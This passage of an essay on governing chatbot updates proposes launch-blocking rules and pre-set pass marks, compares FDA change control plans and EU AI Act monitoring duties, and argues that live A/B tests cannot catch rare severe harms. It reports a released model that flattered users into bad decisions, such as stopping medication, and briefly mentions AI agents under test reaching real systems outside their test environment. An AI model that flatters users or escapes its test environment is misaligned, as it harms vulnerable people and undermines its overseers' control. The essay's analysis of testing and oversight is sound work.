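OpenAI responded to the failure by promising to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It didn't say who would make the decision or what would lift a block. A fuller rule could work like this:

1. Before testing starts, the company lists the faults it won't release and the measures that could detect each of them.
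2. Any of those measures can block the release. A failed safety test is enough, as is a guardrail metric outside its margin or a written objection from the expert testers, even if they can't yet put a number on it.
3. A good result on a measure that can't detect the fault doesn't lift the block.
4. The person who rules on the block isn't responsible for the launch date or for growth, and gives reasons in writing.
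5. The testers and engineers have a fixed time, such as a week, to turn the objection into a test, with the pass mark set before anyone sees the results. The block ends if the update passes.

The objection to HH was that it validated people too much. Staff could have tested for this in perhaps a few days. They could have written 200 messages in which users describe bad plans or false beliefs, and collected answers from HH, GG and an older version. Readers who didn't know which model had written which answer would then have picked the more flattering one in each pair. If they had picked HH over the older version in 120 of 200 pairs, the result would have been nearly three standard errors above an even split.

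Testers will sometimes object to a release without being able to say precisely what is wrong. The person in charge then has to judge, and should lean towards delay when the possible harm is serious or hard to reverse. A vague objection to a new formatting style doesn't justify the same patience. The company should also record every objection and how it turned out. Testers who raise false alarms about nearly every update will eventually lose influence, and it is better to discount their objections because of their record than because a deadline is close.

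The rule takes time to apply, so it suits monthly updates better than a loop like Cursor's, which releases a new model every few hours. A company that releases this often could use automated guardrails to approve or reject individual updates, and have experts review each week's accumulated changes against a fixed older version.

OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers can explain why they dislike a response, which a thumbs-down doesn't show, but people who sign up to test a chatbot early are probably keener on it than most. If they like flattery as much as other users do, they are no more likely to mark a model down for it.

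### Fixing the pass mark in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical software that keeps changing. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes that follow it need no new application.

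A plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks, including those of all the changes combined. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends several safeguards that a developer of chatbots could copy:

- The manufacturer sets the pass mark for each change beforehand.
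- Developers have no access to the test data, and if the manufacturer plans to reuse the data, it explains how it will keep them from learning too much from the results.
- Each new version faces both the original device and the latest version.
- If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again if an analysis shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

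One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The sensitivity requirement is a non-inferiority test, like those used for guardrail metrics, so a version that might miss too many emergencies fails no matter how many false alarms it removes.

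In a variation on the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can claim this ability.

OpenAI could decide how much weight to give the testers' objection after seeing the A/B results. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can't relax its pass mark after seeing its results. The guidance isn't binding, but selling a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally illegal. FDA also considers plans for software that updates itself automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on such updates. The manufacturer still runs the tests, so the arrangement relies on it keeping honest records.

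A change control plan might not have stopped OpenAI from releasing HH, because nobody might have thought to include sycophancy in it. Unlike ChatGPT, medical software also has a defined purpose, which limits what its makers have to foresee. OpenAI admits that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, when this wasn't a main concern. People can start using a general chatbot in riskier ways without any change to the model, and a plan that covers only the developer's changes won't detect that.

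FDA is finding its approach harder to apply to generative AI, whose answers vary and whose uses are more open-ended. It published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. According to The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that monitoring may have to cover the general-purpose model a device is built on as well as the manufacturer's own. FDA's discussion paper sets no policy, and the agency is taking comments until 19 October.

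### Monitoring as a legal duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring after release for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. As with FDA's plans, if a system goes on learning after its release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't trigger a new assessment. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in which a system's biased output influences its later input.

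These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category, so even then Article 72 wouldn't automatically cover a case like GPT-4o's. (The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.)

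A duty to monitor also does not specify what the provider should look for. A company could collect thumbs-up ratings for years and never find out that its model was flattering people into bad decisions. The law will help most where regulators require measures that can detect the relevant harm and a stated threshold at which the provider must act.

### When a live test is the wrong test

Monitoring and rollback are reasonable protection against faults that a company can undo. If an update makes ChatGPT's answers too long, users lose some time before the company restores the old version. Monitoring and rollback are not reasonable protection against severe harms, because a live test can detect these only after they happen.

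Small A/B tests reveal little about rare harms, and a test large enough to detect them may be indefensible. If a harm occurs in one conversation in a million, detecting a doubling of that rate would take at least 16 million conversations per version. By then, the new version would have produced about 32 cases, 16 more than the old one. If each case were a death, no company could justify completing the test.

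A staged rollout exposes fewer people to harm but doesn't remove the risk. It fails completely when a single use could do enormous damage, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, or when the victims never agreed to use the product. Developers have to look for these dangers before release, using fixed tests, deliberate attacks on the model and simulations. If the results are unclear, they have to withhold the model or the dangerous ability. An earlier model's record of live use without incidents can't replace this evidence, because a more capable model may do things the earlier one couldn't.

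In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real computer systems outside the test environment. A pre-release test can therefore cause the damage it is meant to prevent, so developers have to secure the environment before they know what the agent can do.

OpenAI tests extensively for recognised catastrophic risks before launch, but expects to learn about subtler matters, such as tone, from real use. The GPT-4o case shows that a change of tone can also cause severe harm. Such a change is trivial for most users and easy to reverse, but a person who has stopped taking medication because a chatbot encouraged it may not recover when the company restores the old version. Release tests for a product that people consult in a crisis therefore have to include simulated conversations with vulnerable people, which experts can write without putting real users at risk.
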